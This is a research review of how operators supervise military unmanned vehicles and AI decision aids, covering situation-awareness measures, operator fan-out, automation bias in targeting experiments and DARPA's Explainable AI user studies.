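The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) lets testers question operators while the mission runs and the screens stay on. Testers signal that they have a question and ask it once the operator accepts. The delay before accepting reflects workload, and the time taken to answer reflects awareness, since an operator who knows the situation answers at once or knows where to look. If one operator answers a question about fuel in two seconds and another needs nine, both may be right, but the second had to search for the answer. SPAM suits live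 exercises better than SAGAT, but each question adds work. Operators may also put off questions until a quiet moment, so the answers can overstate their awareness at the busiest times.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire. In its short form, operators rate the demand on their attention, the attention they had available and their understanding of the situation. The score is:

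awareness = understanding − (demand − available attention)

SART scores mix situation awareness with workload, which testers usually want to separate. The score is understanding minus demand plus available attention, each rated from 1 to 7. An operator who rates understanding 6, demand 6 and available attention 5 scores 5. On a quiet mission, the same operator might lower only the demand rating, to 2, and score 9. The score nearly doubles because the mission was easier, although the operator's understanding is the same.

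A more serious problem is that operators can't report what they have missed. An operator who believes that all four of their drones are searching, when one has lost its link and is circling, would rate their understanding highly. A colleague who noticed the lost link, and now worries about what that drone has missed, might give a lower rating despite knowing more. Some of the Vincennes crew were sure that the airliner was descending and would presumably have rated their understanding highly.

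*The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Endsley, addresses the gap between the two kinds of measure, according to the publication list of her company, SA Technologies. Self-ratings are still useful because testers who collect both SART and SAGAT scores can find operators who are confident but wrong, and who are therefore unlikely to ask for help.

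Even a good awareness score is only a moderate guide to performance. Across 77 papers that compared the two, the average association was roughly medium-sized for all ten awareness measures. Choosing a measure is also difficult because most reviews cover a single tool or field. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) therefore gathered the systematic reviews from every field and compared their findings on the soundness of each measure.

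### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Armed forces have long wanted one operator to control several unmanned vehicles. Olsen and Wood proposed a formula for the limit, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a vehicle works usefully after each contact with the operator, and interaction time is how long each contact takes. In the supply convoy described earlier, each lorry needed help every 15 minutes and the supervisor took three minutes to give it, so the fan-out is 15 ÷ 3 = 5. With five lorries, the supervisor would spend all 60 minutes of every hour answering requests, so the formula gives the number of vehicles that leaves no time for anything else.

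In Olsen and Wood's simulations, people searched for targets with up to 18 robots available. With the most independent robots, fan-out reached nine in uncluttered environments and five in more cluttered ones.

Other studies found a similar useful limit, using different measures. Trouvain and Wolf had participants inspect sites with two, four or eight simulated ground robots. Participants completed more inspections with four robots than with two, but no more with eight than with four. The robots' average wait for a human more than doubled when their number rose from two to four, so part of the added capacity was already being wasted. In a simulated search for disaster victims by Wang, Lewis and colleagues, participants found more victims with eight robots than with four or 12, while their perceived workload rose with every increase. Miller's calculation suggested that an operator who only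 authorised weapon releases would become overloaded at 13 drones, at the target density he expected.

The way an operator controls automation can also affect workload and situation awareness. Under "management by consent", the automation waits for approval, while under "management by exception", it acts unless the operator stops it. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two with people controlling one, two or four simulated drones. Management by consent led to the most targets destroyed per missile and the best situation awareness, but it raised workload when the automation was 95% reliable, because participants double-checked it. A later experiment by Ruff's group found no significant performance advantage for management by consent.

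Cummings and Mitchell found that, under management by exception, operators of four simulated drones scored highest on perceiving and understanding the situation, but not on projecting what would happen next. They also destroyed more targets by mistake than they did with less automation. A programme that chose between the two arrangements by testing whether operators knew what was on the map would therefore have picked the one that led to more mistaken strikes.

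### The RoboLeader experiments

The US Army Research Laboratory tried to raise the limit by putting a software agent, RoboLeader, between the operator and the robots. The agent proposed a new route when a robot met an obstacle or when intelligence arrived about a new area. In *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010), 30 paid volunteers from the Orlando area searched a simulated town for ten armed insurgents and ten roadside bombs. Half had the agent's help, and the others planned new routes themselves. Everyone did one scenario with four robots and one with eight, each lasting about 30 minutes. Five times in each scenario, the screen went blank and participants answered a question, such as which areas the robots had searched. This procedure is similar to SAGAT.

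| Average result | No agent, 4 robots | No agent, 8 robots | RoboLeader, 4 robots | RoboLeader, 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, of 20 | 15.0 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| Awareness questions right, of 5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 67 | 71 | 61 | 67 |

Doubling the number of robots made participants find fewer of the same 20 targets. It also cut correct answers to situation awareness questions by almost half, while average workload rose only from 64 to 69. A tester who measured only workload would have missed most of the decline in performance and awareness.

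That five-point rise was also small compared with the differences between people. With four robots, women rated their workload at 75 on average and men at 56, a gap nearly four times as large as the effect of doubling the robots. The experiment doesn't show whether the men found the task easier or used the scale differently. Either way, testers who gave only one group the aid could mistake a difference between the groups for an effect of the aid. Testing each operator with and without the aid avoids this.

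RoboLeader shortened the missions by about 13%, from 23.8 to 20.7 minutes, but it did not detectably change targets found, situation awareness or workload. With only 15 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest reduction in workload. Participants with RoboLeader also opened the robots' video feeds less often, which Chen and colleagues describe as complacency. The evidence is weak, because people who opened more feeds did not find significantly more targets, and shorter missions alone could have led to fewer clicks.

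The agent in that experiment never made an error. In a follow-up, the laboratory gave 40 people four robots and a RoboLeader that was right 60% or 90% of the time. When it erred, it proposed unnecessary route changes to half of the participants and failed to propose necessary ones to the other half. Participants whose agent missed events answered about 35% of the awareness questions correctly, compared with about 20% for those whose agent gave false alarms, presumably because they had to watch the map themselves. However, the group whose agent missed events found fewer insurgents than the false-alarm group.

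Awareness and performance therefore moved in opposite directions, as they had for Cummings and Mitchell. Operators have limited attention, so watching the agent more closely leaves less for the video. The comparison is partly confounded, however, because participants whose agent missed events also faced ten real events in each scenario, while the others faced five.

### Agents that show their plans and reasons

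Letting operators see what an agent is trying to do can make supervision easier. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Boyce and colleagues, 2014) proposes a model based on the three levels of awareness. The agent's display should give its current actions and goals, then its reasons, and then what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues tested three levels of transparency. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Every participant worked at all three levels, so differences between people could not distort the comparison. Offering two plans is useful for testing reliance, because testers can make the backup the better plan on some missions and count how often operators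 notice. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) also used a mixed team of vehicles, in a base-defence task, and measured performance, response time, workload and trust calibration.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, report that in user testing, team performance rose and participants calibrated their trust better as the agent became more transparent. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a four-page conference paper by some of the researchers who proposed the model. It is also more relevant to planning than to snap decisions. An operator choosing between two routes may have a minute to read the agent's reasons, while the drone operator in the first section had ten seconds. Explaining a single label also raises different problems from explaining a plan.

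### Whether the older results hold for newer AI

Most of the experiments on how many vehicles one operator can handle are more than 15 years old, and their agents followed rules or scripts. Recent work still broadly finds that people know less about the situation as they take on more. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (2024), Endsley, Dixon and colleagues had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. Better AI is unlikely to remove this limit, because it comes from the operator's attention.

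The numbers of vehicles are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on how long a vehicle can work alone and how much help it needs, and better software changes both. If learning-based driving software in the convoy needed help once an hour instead of four times, and each request still took three minutes, the fan-out would rise from 5 to 20. But a supervisor of 20 lorries would know very little about what most of them were doing.

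Language models complicate the calculation further. An operator can give such an agent an order in ordinary words, which may shorten each contact, but the agent can answer with a paragraph that the operator has to read and check. If giving the order takes half a minute instead of three minutes, but checking the reply takes four, the fan-out falls from 5 to about 3. Operators who skip the check would seem more efficient, with a much higher fan-out. Tests of these agents should therefore record the time operators spend reading and checking, and plant errors in the replies.

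The shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues found for combinations of people and generative AI is indirect evidence here because it does not concern vehicles. Still, there is no sign in it that more fluent AI has made the operator's checking easier.

### What simulators leave out

Researchers could reach these findings because they controlled the simulated world. Chen and colleagues knew where all 20 targets were and gave every participant the same number of events, so they could trace a drop in performance to the extra robots. In a field exercise, a cloud or a lost radio link might have caused the drop. SAGAT depends on the same control because researchers have to know the right answers to the questions they ask operators.

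The absolute numbers are weaker evidence. The RoboLeader volunteers had only about an hour of training, so experienced soldiers might manage eight robots better. They might also do worse under fire, with a commander on the radio and one robot stuck in a ditch. A programme can therefore use a simulator to compare four robots with eight, but it should not write the resulting score into a requirement.

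Simulator studies also produce overload much more easily than underload. Researchers can keep a person busy by presenting twenty targets in half an hour, but an operator on an eight-hour watch may see none, and few researchers can pay 30 volunteers to sit through such watches until a target appears.

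## Experiments with military personnel given AI targeting advice

The participants who searched for insurgents with RoboLeader were civilian volunteers, and the Army aviators who chose when to use automation did not select targets. Four newer studies gave participants targeting advice and recorded how they responded.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the general public on recognising aircraft. Kahn and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler (2026), in *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution), asked Israeli military personnel to judge proposed strikes. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, had Australian trainee officers decide whether to shoot people they saw on video.

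| Study | Participants | Decision | Advice | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Is this aircraft friendly or hostile? | From an AI or a human analyst, either well tested or still in testing | Changes of answer after the advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, compared with 702 young members of the public | The same | The same | Changes of answer, and whether the advice was right |
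| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Should this strike go ahead? | From a replica of a real AI aid or from human intelligence officers | Willingness to approve |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire? | Labels on the video: right, wrong or absent | Correct decisions |

### Recognising aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn taught each participant to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. Participants practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then classified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden. In about eight rounds in nine, a supposed team member then recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and the participant could keep the first answer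 or change it. The researchers chose at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often when more of the picture was hidden, and less often when they had done well in practice. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

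Horowitz and Kahn's main result is that people's chance of switching after AI advice varied with how much they knew about AI. They combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into a score from 0 to 1. In their statistical model, the chance of switching was 20% at the lowest score, rose to 25%, and fell to 16% at the highest. They liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

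The evidence is weaker for the falling part of the curve than for the rising part. The published coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of the sample the model predicts only that switching rises with AI background. The 16% appears to be the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, about the highest score in the sample, the same equation gives roughly 19%. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the average score, and so fit the theory better. But there were few real experts at the top of the scale, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

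Changing an answer is also not necessarily a sign of bias, because half of the advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn come closer to measuring bias in a separate analysis of people who did badly during practice. Among those with the least AI background, only about half of the switches after AI advice corrected a mistake, and the rest turned a right answer into a wrong one. Among those with the most, nearly 70% of the switches were corrections. This is better evidence than the curve that AI knowledge helps people use advice well, because it accounts for whether the advice was right.

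### Cadets and young members of the public

Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on cadets in May 2025. For comparison they took everyone in the earlier sample who was 25 or younger and had attended university, which made the average age in both groups about 22. Cadets changed their answers less often. The paper gives the difference in several forms, which are easy to confuse:

| Young public | Cadets | What the figure counts |
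|---|---|---|
| 23% | 14% | Any change of answer, in all rounds with advice |
| 11.6% | 6.5% | Changes of answer, in the paper's comparison of types of advice |
| 9.0% | 3.9% | Following wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice |
| 18.2% | 8.3% | Following wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds in which that advice was wrong |

The paper's direct count of automation bias gives rates of 9.0% for the public (143 of 1,592 rounds) and 3.9% for the cadets (20 of 516). Those totals match the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because a hidden feature meant participants could not check the advice by eye. The advice was right in about half of the easier rounds, so nobody could have made this error in them. Leaving those rounds out roughly doubles the rates, to 18.2% and 8.3% after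 statistical adjustment for differences between the groups. The 8.3% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) is the better estimate of how often a cadet accepts the aid's mistakes.

The first two pairs of figures in the table include changes of answer whether the advice was right or wrong, so neither pair measures bias. The paper does not explain why the second pair is about half as large as the first.

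Cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rates were almost equal (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which is sensible if the claim is true. Overstating an aid's test results would probably lead the same cadets to accept more of its mistakes.

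### Whether West Point explains the difference

The authors suggest that military training and education about AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so other differences between the two groups could explain the result.

The most important difference between the cadets and the young public is skill at the task. Cadets classified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, and the young public 52%. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the typical member of the public had hardly learned the task, even without time pressure or hidden features. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep a first answer and loses nothing by following the advice. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice mainly because they could see that it was wrong.

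Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the cadets still followed wrong advice significantly less often. This makes skill a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Someone who guesses every time gets at least four of the five right about 19% of the time, so the adjustment treats some guessers as skilled.

The paper's analysis gives little support to AI education as the cause. Cadets scored higher than the public on AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but neither that score nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice in the comparison. Military training may still matter in another way, such as by teaching people to look carefully at aircraft.

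The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. This is reasonable for the ability to recognise a wing tip but less convincing for the willingness to believe an algorithm, since chatbots came into wide use between the two surveys. That could have made young people more trusting or more wary, so the direction of any distortion is unclear. The groups also differed in composition, with men making up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample, which came from nine countries. A survey of American university students in the same month as the cadets would have removed several of these doubts.

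The response rate is a smaller problem. Of 529 cadets invited, 236 (44.6%) completed the survey, in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. If the other 293 had followed wrong advice as often as the public did (18%), the rate for the whole class would have been about 14%. For the class to match the public, those 293 would have had to follow wrong advice about 26% of the time.

### An aversion figure that includes agreement

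Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was about equally common in the two groups, at 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, and much more common than automation bias. They count aversion whenever a participant did not switch to the AI's correct answer, which appears to include participants who had already given that answer.

A rough calculation of how much this could matter assumes that exactly half of the AI's advice was right and that participants were as accurate in the real rounds as in practice.

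| Easier rounds with right AI advice | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 796 | 258 |
| Participant kept the first answer | 718 | 229 |
| First answer was already right | 414 | 199 |
| Participant was wrong and rejected the correction | 304 of 382 (80%) | 30 of 59 (51%) |

On these assumptions, cadets were much more willing than the public to accept a correction. The gap would be smaller if time pressure and hidden features reduced the cadets' accuracy, which is likely, and 59 rounds are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Still, the published figures do not establish that the two groups were equally averse to AI advice, or that aversion is the more common problem. The researchers could settle this by counting only the rounds in which participants initially disagreed with the AI.

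### Deciding whether to shoot

Boshuijzen-van Burken et al. tested 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each controlled a simulated weapon 500 metres from colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Participants watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person approached and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or a camera. They aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Some clips carried labels that imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial system for detecting and classifying objects. Some of the labels were wrong.

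The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the correct decision. After a first round with 54 people, the researchers suspected that the video had been too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 people. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, and the labels still had no significant effect. However, nearly half of the second group were second-year students, compared with none of the first, so the drop in accuracy may not be due to the darkening and blurring alone.

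Some decisions were hard even with clear video. One set of clips showed a person coming out of a cabin with either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. In the researchers' model, participants made the correct decision about 94% of the time when that person wore military clothing and held a rifle, but only 32% of the time when the object was a camera, which means they usually shot at the person holding it. A label identifying the object could have prevented many of those shots, but correct labels produced no detectable improvement.

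In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian Army Journal article on the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that participants seemed confident enough in their own eyes to give the labels no significant weight. One possible reason is that the researchers had told them beforehand that labels could be wrong. Another is that people tend to prefer a familiar source, in this case their own sight, even when they accept that an unfamiliar one is as accurate. Relying little on the labels was also the best policy in this experiment, because they were wrong as often as right, but ignoring an aid that is right 95% of the time would be a mistake.

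The study had so few participants that it could have missed a sizeable effect. Each of the 27 participants in the blurred round saw six clips from each of the two sets, so the set with the cabin produced 162 decisions, or about 54 for each type of label. When the clip showed a person in military clothing with a rifle, participants decided correctly an estimated 87% of the time with a wrong label and about 70% with none. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is too large to treat as zero. A wrong label may have helped by drawing attention to the object, or the difference may be due to chance. Dobos and colleagues warn that it would be hasty to conclude that labels will have no effect in battle.

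### Approving a strike

The Israeli participants judged information about a possible strike, which came from either an AI aid or human intelligence officers. Unlike the Australian trainees, they could not look at the target themselves. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting aid for the study. According to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the study is an experimental survey with simulated scenarios.

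The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the researchers' main conclusion that they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI aid. The gap was widest when expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his co-authors found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

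The result is good evidence that the source of a recommendation affects decisions. It does not establish algorithm aversion, which normally means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better. Participants' preference for one source over the other may be justified if they know less about how the machine reached its conclusion.

Officers who prefer human advice can still over-rely on the machine. Suppose they approve 70% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 60% of those that an aid recommends, but only half of the recommendations from each source are sound. The officers trust the aid less than the analysts, yet at least one in six of the strikes they approve on its advice is unsound. Researchers can detect this only if they know which recommendations were right, as they did in the aircraft task.

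Likewise, closing the gap was an improvement if the added information helped participants recognise sound recommendations. But if it only made the aid's output more persuasive, participants would also have approved more unsound strikes.

### Why the results differ

People followed the machine's wrong advice in one study, ignored its labels in another and preferred a human source in a third. These findings do not necessarily conflict. The same officer might take advice about an aircraft they could barely see, disregard a label on a person in plain view, and want a human analyst's word before approving a strike that would kill civilians.

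Whether people can check the advice seems to explain much of the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched more often when more of the aircraft was hidden and when they were worse at the task. The Australian trainees could see the object and mostly relied on what they saw. The Israeli participants had to decide how much to believe someone else's account, so their approvals depended more on the source.

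The stakes also differed. In the aircraft task, participants didn't have to consider civilian deaths, and a mistake led only to a wrong classification. The Israeli researchers varied the expected civilian harm and found that participants distrusted the aid more as it increased. The Australian task also involved killing, but the trainees had their own view of the threat and a rule for opening fire.

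The advisers also differed between studies. In the aircraft task, the AI and the human gave the same one-word recommendation, and cadets treated them almost alike. The Israeli aid was a replica of a real system, and press reports had made such systems controversial in Israel, so some participants may already have had opinions about it. The Australian researchers warned trainees that the labels could be wrong, whereas half of the advisers in the aircraft task were described as extensively tested.

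The Australian video and the Israeli replica were both more realistic than still pictures of aircraft, and participants did not defer to the machine in either study. But one study compared labels with no labels, and the other compared a machine with human officers. Because the comparisons differ, these results give no reason to expect that an even more realistic test would reduce reliance further.

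### Whether soldiers over-trust or under-trust AI advice

Many legal scholars and ethicists worry that operators will approve AI targeting advice without scrutinising it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that AI decision aids add to human judgement without influencing it, drawing on the reported use of such aids by Israeli forces since October 2023. Shereshevsky objects that writers often assert automation bias in targeting without empirical evidence, and that repetition could turn the assumption into conventional wisdom. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists alike assume operators will pay attention to the aid at all.

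The experiments support Shereshevsky and Dobos only on the point that deference to a machine is not automatic, even among people with military training. They do not show that soldiers are generally averse to AI. When the cadets received wrong AI advice, they followed it in about one round in twelve, and the Israeli and Australian studies did not measure how often participants accepted a mistake from an aid that was usually right. The dispute over wartime use is also partly about how long commanders allow for each decision and what they tell operators to accept. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures can instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Operators following such procedures could accept bad advice without any bias of their own.

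Shereshevsky also identifies a danger that exists even when officers do not over-trust AI. He contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. If officers approved 90% of the targets that people found but only 60% of the machine's, they would approve 90 strikes a year from the first source and 30 a day from the second. The AI system would therefore lead to as many strikes in three days as the traditional process did in a year. This argument is hypothetical rather than experimental, but it shows that a lower approval rate does not necessarily mean fewer strikes.

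### What a crew on duty would add

The survey experiments are best at isolating the effect of one piece of information. Researchers randomly assigned whether advice seemed to come from a machine, so they can attribute a difference in approval to the source. Surveys can also test many more people than a field exercise could, at little cost, but they leave out most of the conditions that shape reliance in operational use.

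Participants in the aircraft task spent only minutes with the aid, and half of its advice was wrong. Operators on duty may work for weeks with an aid that seldom errs, which is when complacency becomes a risk. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The ten-round task could therefore underestimate how often a crew would accept a rare mistake from a reliable aid.

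The aircraft task also required participants to answer once before seeing the advice, a step that operators in service may skip. It could not measure errors of omission, such as missing a hostile aircraft because the machine gave no advice, since participants gave only one answer in those cases.

Finally, each participant decided alone. On a crew, one person may see the label, another may report it and a third may authorise the strike, each assuming that someone else has checked it. The altitude error aboard the Vincennes spread in much this way. A survey might find each of these people suitably careful when deciding alone, and so miss the problem. Kahn and colleagues suggest team-based laboratory experiments on how procedures affect reliance. These could give several people separate roles in the same decision, plant a wrong recommendation, and record who, if anyone, checks it before the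 strike goes ahead.

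## Whether explanations help: DARPA's Explainable AI user studies

An operator who doubts a label might want to know why the aid produced it. Most image models cannot give a reason, because they pass each picture through thousands or millions of intermediate values that people can't interpret. From 2017 to 2021 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, paid universities and companies to build AI systems that explained their outputs and to test whether the explanations helped users.

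### The programme and its model of explanation

According to XAITK, the website for the programme's software, DARPA wanted to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems better. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes eleven teams that built explainable systems and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, that studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

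The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analytics, software searches large collections of images, video and text and recommends items to an intelligence analyst, who must decide which to report. In autonomy, an operator sends an autonomous vehicle on missions and must decide which tasks to give it in future. The drone aid that labels missile launchers is closer to the analyst's problem.

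DARPA expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because the most accurate learning methods tended to be the hardest to explain. Some teams altered neural networks to learn features people could recognise, and others used models with a readable structure. Still others experimented on a finished model and fitted a simpler one that behaved in roughly the same way. The resulting explanation describes the simpler model, so it can be wrong about the original.

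The evaluations followed a psychological model, summarised in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), in which explanations should give users a better mental model of the system and improve performance, and these should lead to appropriate trust. Suppose the drone aid highlights the part of each vehicle that most affected its label. Over several missions, an operator notices that the highlight usually runs the length of the vehicle and concludes that the aid responds to length. The operator starts checking the labels on long lorries and catches more errors. They then rely on the aid in open country but not near a timber yard, where long lorries are common.

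Any of these steps can fail, so DARPA's evaluators wanted to measure them separately. Users rated the explanations for clarity and usefulness, and evaluators also measured task performance and whether users knew when to trust the system. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes how researchers often test mental models by asking people to predict a system's output or its failures. An operator who knows that the aid confuses lorries with launchers should be able to predict which vehicles it will misidentify.

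The evaluation plan had four conditions:

| Condition | What participants used |
|---|---|
| With explanation | The explainable system, with an explanation for every output |
| Without explanation | The same system with no explanations |
| Partial explanation | The same system with some parts of the explanations removed |
| Control | A leading system of the ordinary kind, which could not explain its outputs |

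The control condition is there because an explainable system may be less accurate than an ordinary one. If the explainable drone aid were right 85% of the time and the ordinary one 92%, explanations could improve a crew's results, but the crew could still do worse than with the ordinary aid.

In his 2021 briefing *Explainable AI (XAI)*, programme manager Turek put the total number of participants at 12,700. About 10,800 of them took part on their own, for example through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. The total is large for this field, but most of the evidence comes from members of the public doing short tasks without supervision.

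### Predicting when a system will be wrong

Several teams used visual question answering (VQA), in which a system receives a picture and a question, such as "What room is this?", and gives a short answer. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), which DARPA partly funded, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues asked 280 online workers to each predict how such a system would do on 100 pictures. Some predicted whether its answer would be right, and others predicted the answer itself. During the first 50 pictures, some workers saw the system's actual result after each prediction. The researchers then tested everyone on the other 50.

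Always predicting "right" would have scored 58%. Workers who received no feedback scored 63%, and feedback raised the score by 13 percentage points. When workers had to predict the exact answer, feedback raised the score from 21% to 51%. Feedback taught them patterns in the system's answers, such as answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed.

Explanations had no such effect. The researchers tried a chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers and two kinds of map showing which parts of the picture had influenced it. None made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. They had divided the 280 workers among many conditions, so they could have missed a modest benefit. When they tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

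*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) reported better results with a similar task. The study divided 90 people into six groups of 15. One group received no explanations, and the others received maps, outlines of the important objects, written sentences or a combination. Over 10,513 trials, the groups with explanations were better at predicting whether the system would answer correctly. The gain was statistically significant only when the system was wrong, which is when an operator most needs help.

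Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was. With the explanations they rated highly, they predicted better when the system was right but worse when it was wrong. A programme that chose explanations by user rating could therefore end up with the ones most likely to mislead operators about the aid's mistakes.

The average gain may also not carry over to an aid used in the field. Alipour's participants made their predictions before they saw the system's answer, so the experiment did not test whether they would accept a wrong one. Some explanations also included labels and descriptions that people had written for the pictures, which could expose a mistake by adding information the system did not have. A drone aid filming a new road would have no such descriptions.

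Explanations also slowed people down. Participants had up to an hour to complete as many trials as they could. Those without explanations averaged 275 trials, and those who received every kind averaged 56, although they spent some of that time rating the explanations. The group with every kind did not predict better than the others. In interviews, some of its members said they had too much information, and some were confused when explanations conflicted.

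### Learning how an agent behaves

Teams working on autonomy often tested explanations with strategy games. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study at Oregon State University in which 124 participants without AI training watched an agent choose which of four objects to attack. One group saw maps of the features that most affected the agent's choice, another saw bars showing the points it expected from each action, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent's method significantly better than the group that saw neither.

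The two kinds of explanation revealed different faults. The agent expected penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight people who noticed this had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to be destroyed, ten had seen the maps. However, describing the agent better did not make people's predictions reliable. In every group, success at predicting its next move varied widely from one decision to the next and showed no sign of improving over the 14 decisions.

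The same laboratory then adapted the after-action review, a structured discussion that the US Army devised in the 1970s. Participants predicted what an agent should do, watched what it did, studied the explanation, and wrote down why it had acted that way and what they would change. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that people who followed this procedure submitted an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for those who did not. Those who followed it also found more of the agent's ten known faults, and more of their reports were correct. Both groups had the same explanations, so the difference came from the review. This result is practical for armed forces because their units already know how to hold such reviews.

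Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, came closest to testing reliance. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes its experiment with the strategy game StarCraft II. Players defended a base with two squads and could hand one to an AI agent. The researchers had sabotaged the agent so that it failed in about a third of the attacks, for example whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players first played alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent again after studying explanations of its past actions.

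Participants' results improved significantly only after the explanations. They became better at judging when to hand over a squad, and some used their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the area where the agent would fail. This is the behaviour a commander would want from someone supervising an autonomous vehicle. But the explanations came last, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. Druce and colleagues also do not give the number of participants. The researchers had planted failures that followed simple rules, and real models may not have weaknesses that anyone can describe in one sentence.

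The participants also needed an experimenter to lead them through the display and have them read explanations aloud. Even so, some rejected correct explanations on the grounds that no human would fail in that way, and others described the agent as "scared of the big enemies". An earlier version of the experiment had little success because the game was too complex to explain to a newcomer in an hour.

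Druce's team had also found an agent that played the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person and seemed to dodge its enemies cleverly. But its score collapsed when the researchers removed enemies or moved the player. It had memorised good moves for familiar positions and had learned no general rule that would explain them. Explaining one of its moves as an attempt to avoid an enemy would have sounded convincing but been wrong.

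### What the programme found overall

Turek summarised the results, reporting that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for people to need them. They helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Turek gave no effect sizes, so the findings can help predict when explanations will be useful, but not how much they will help.

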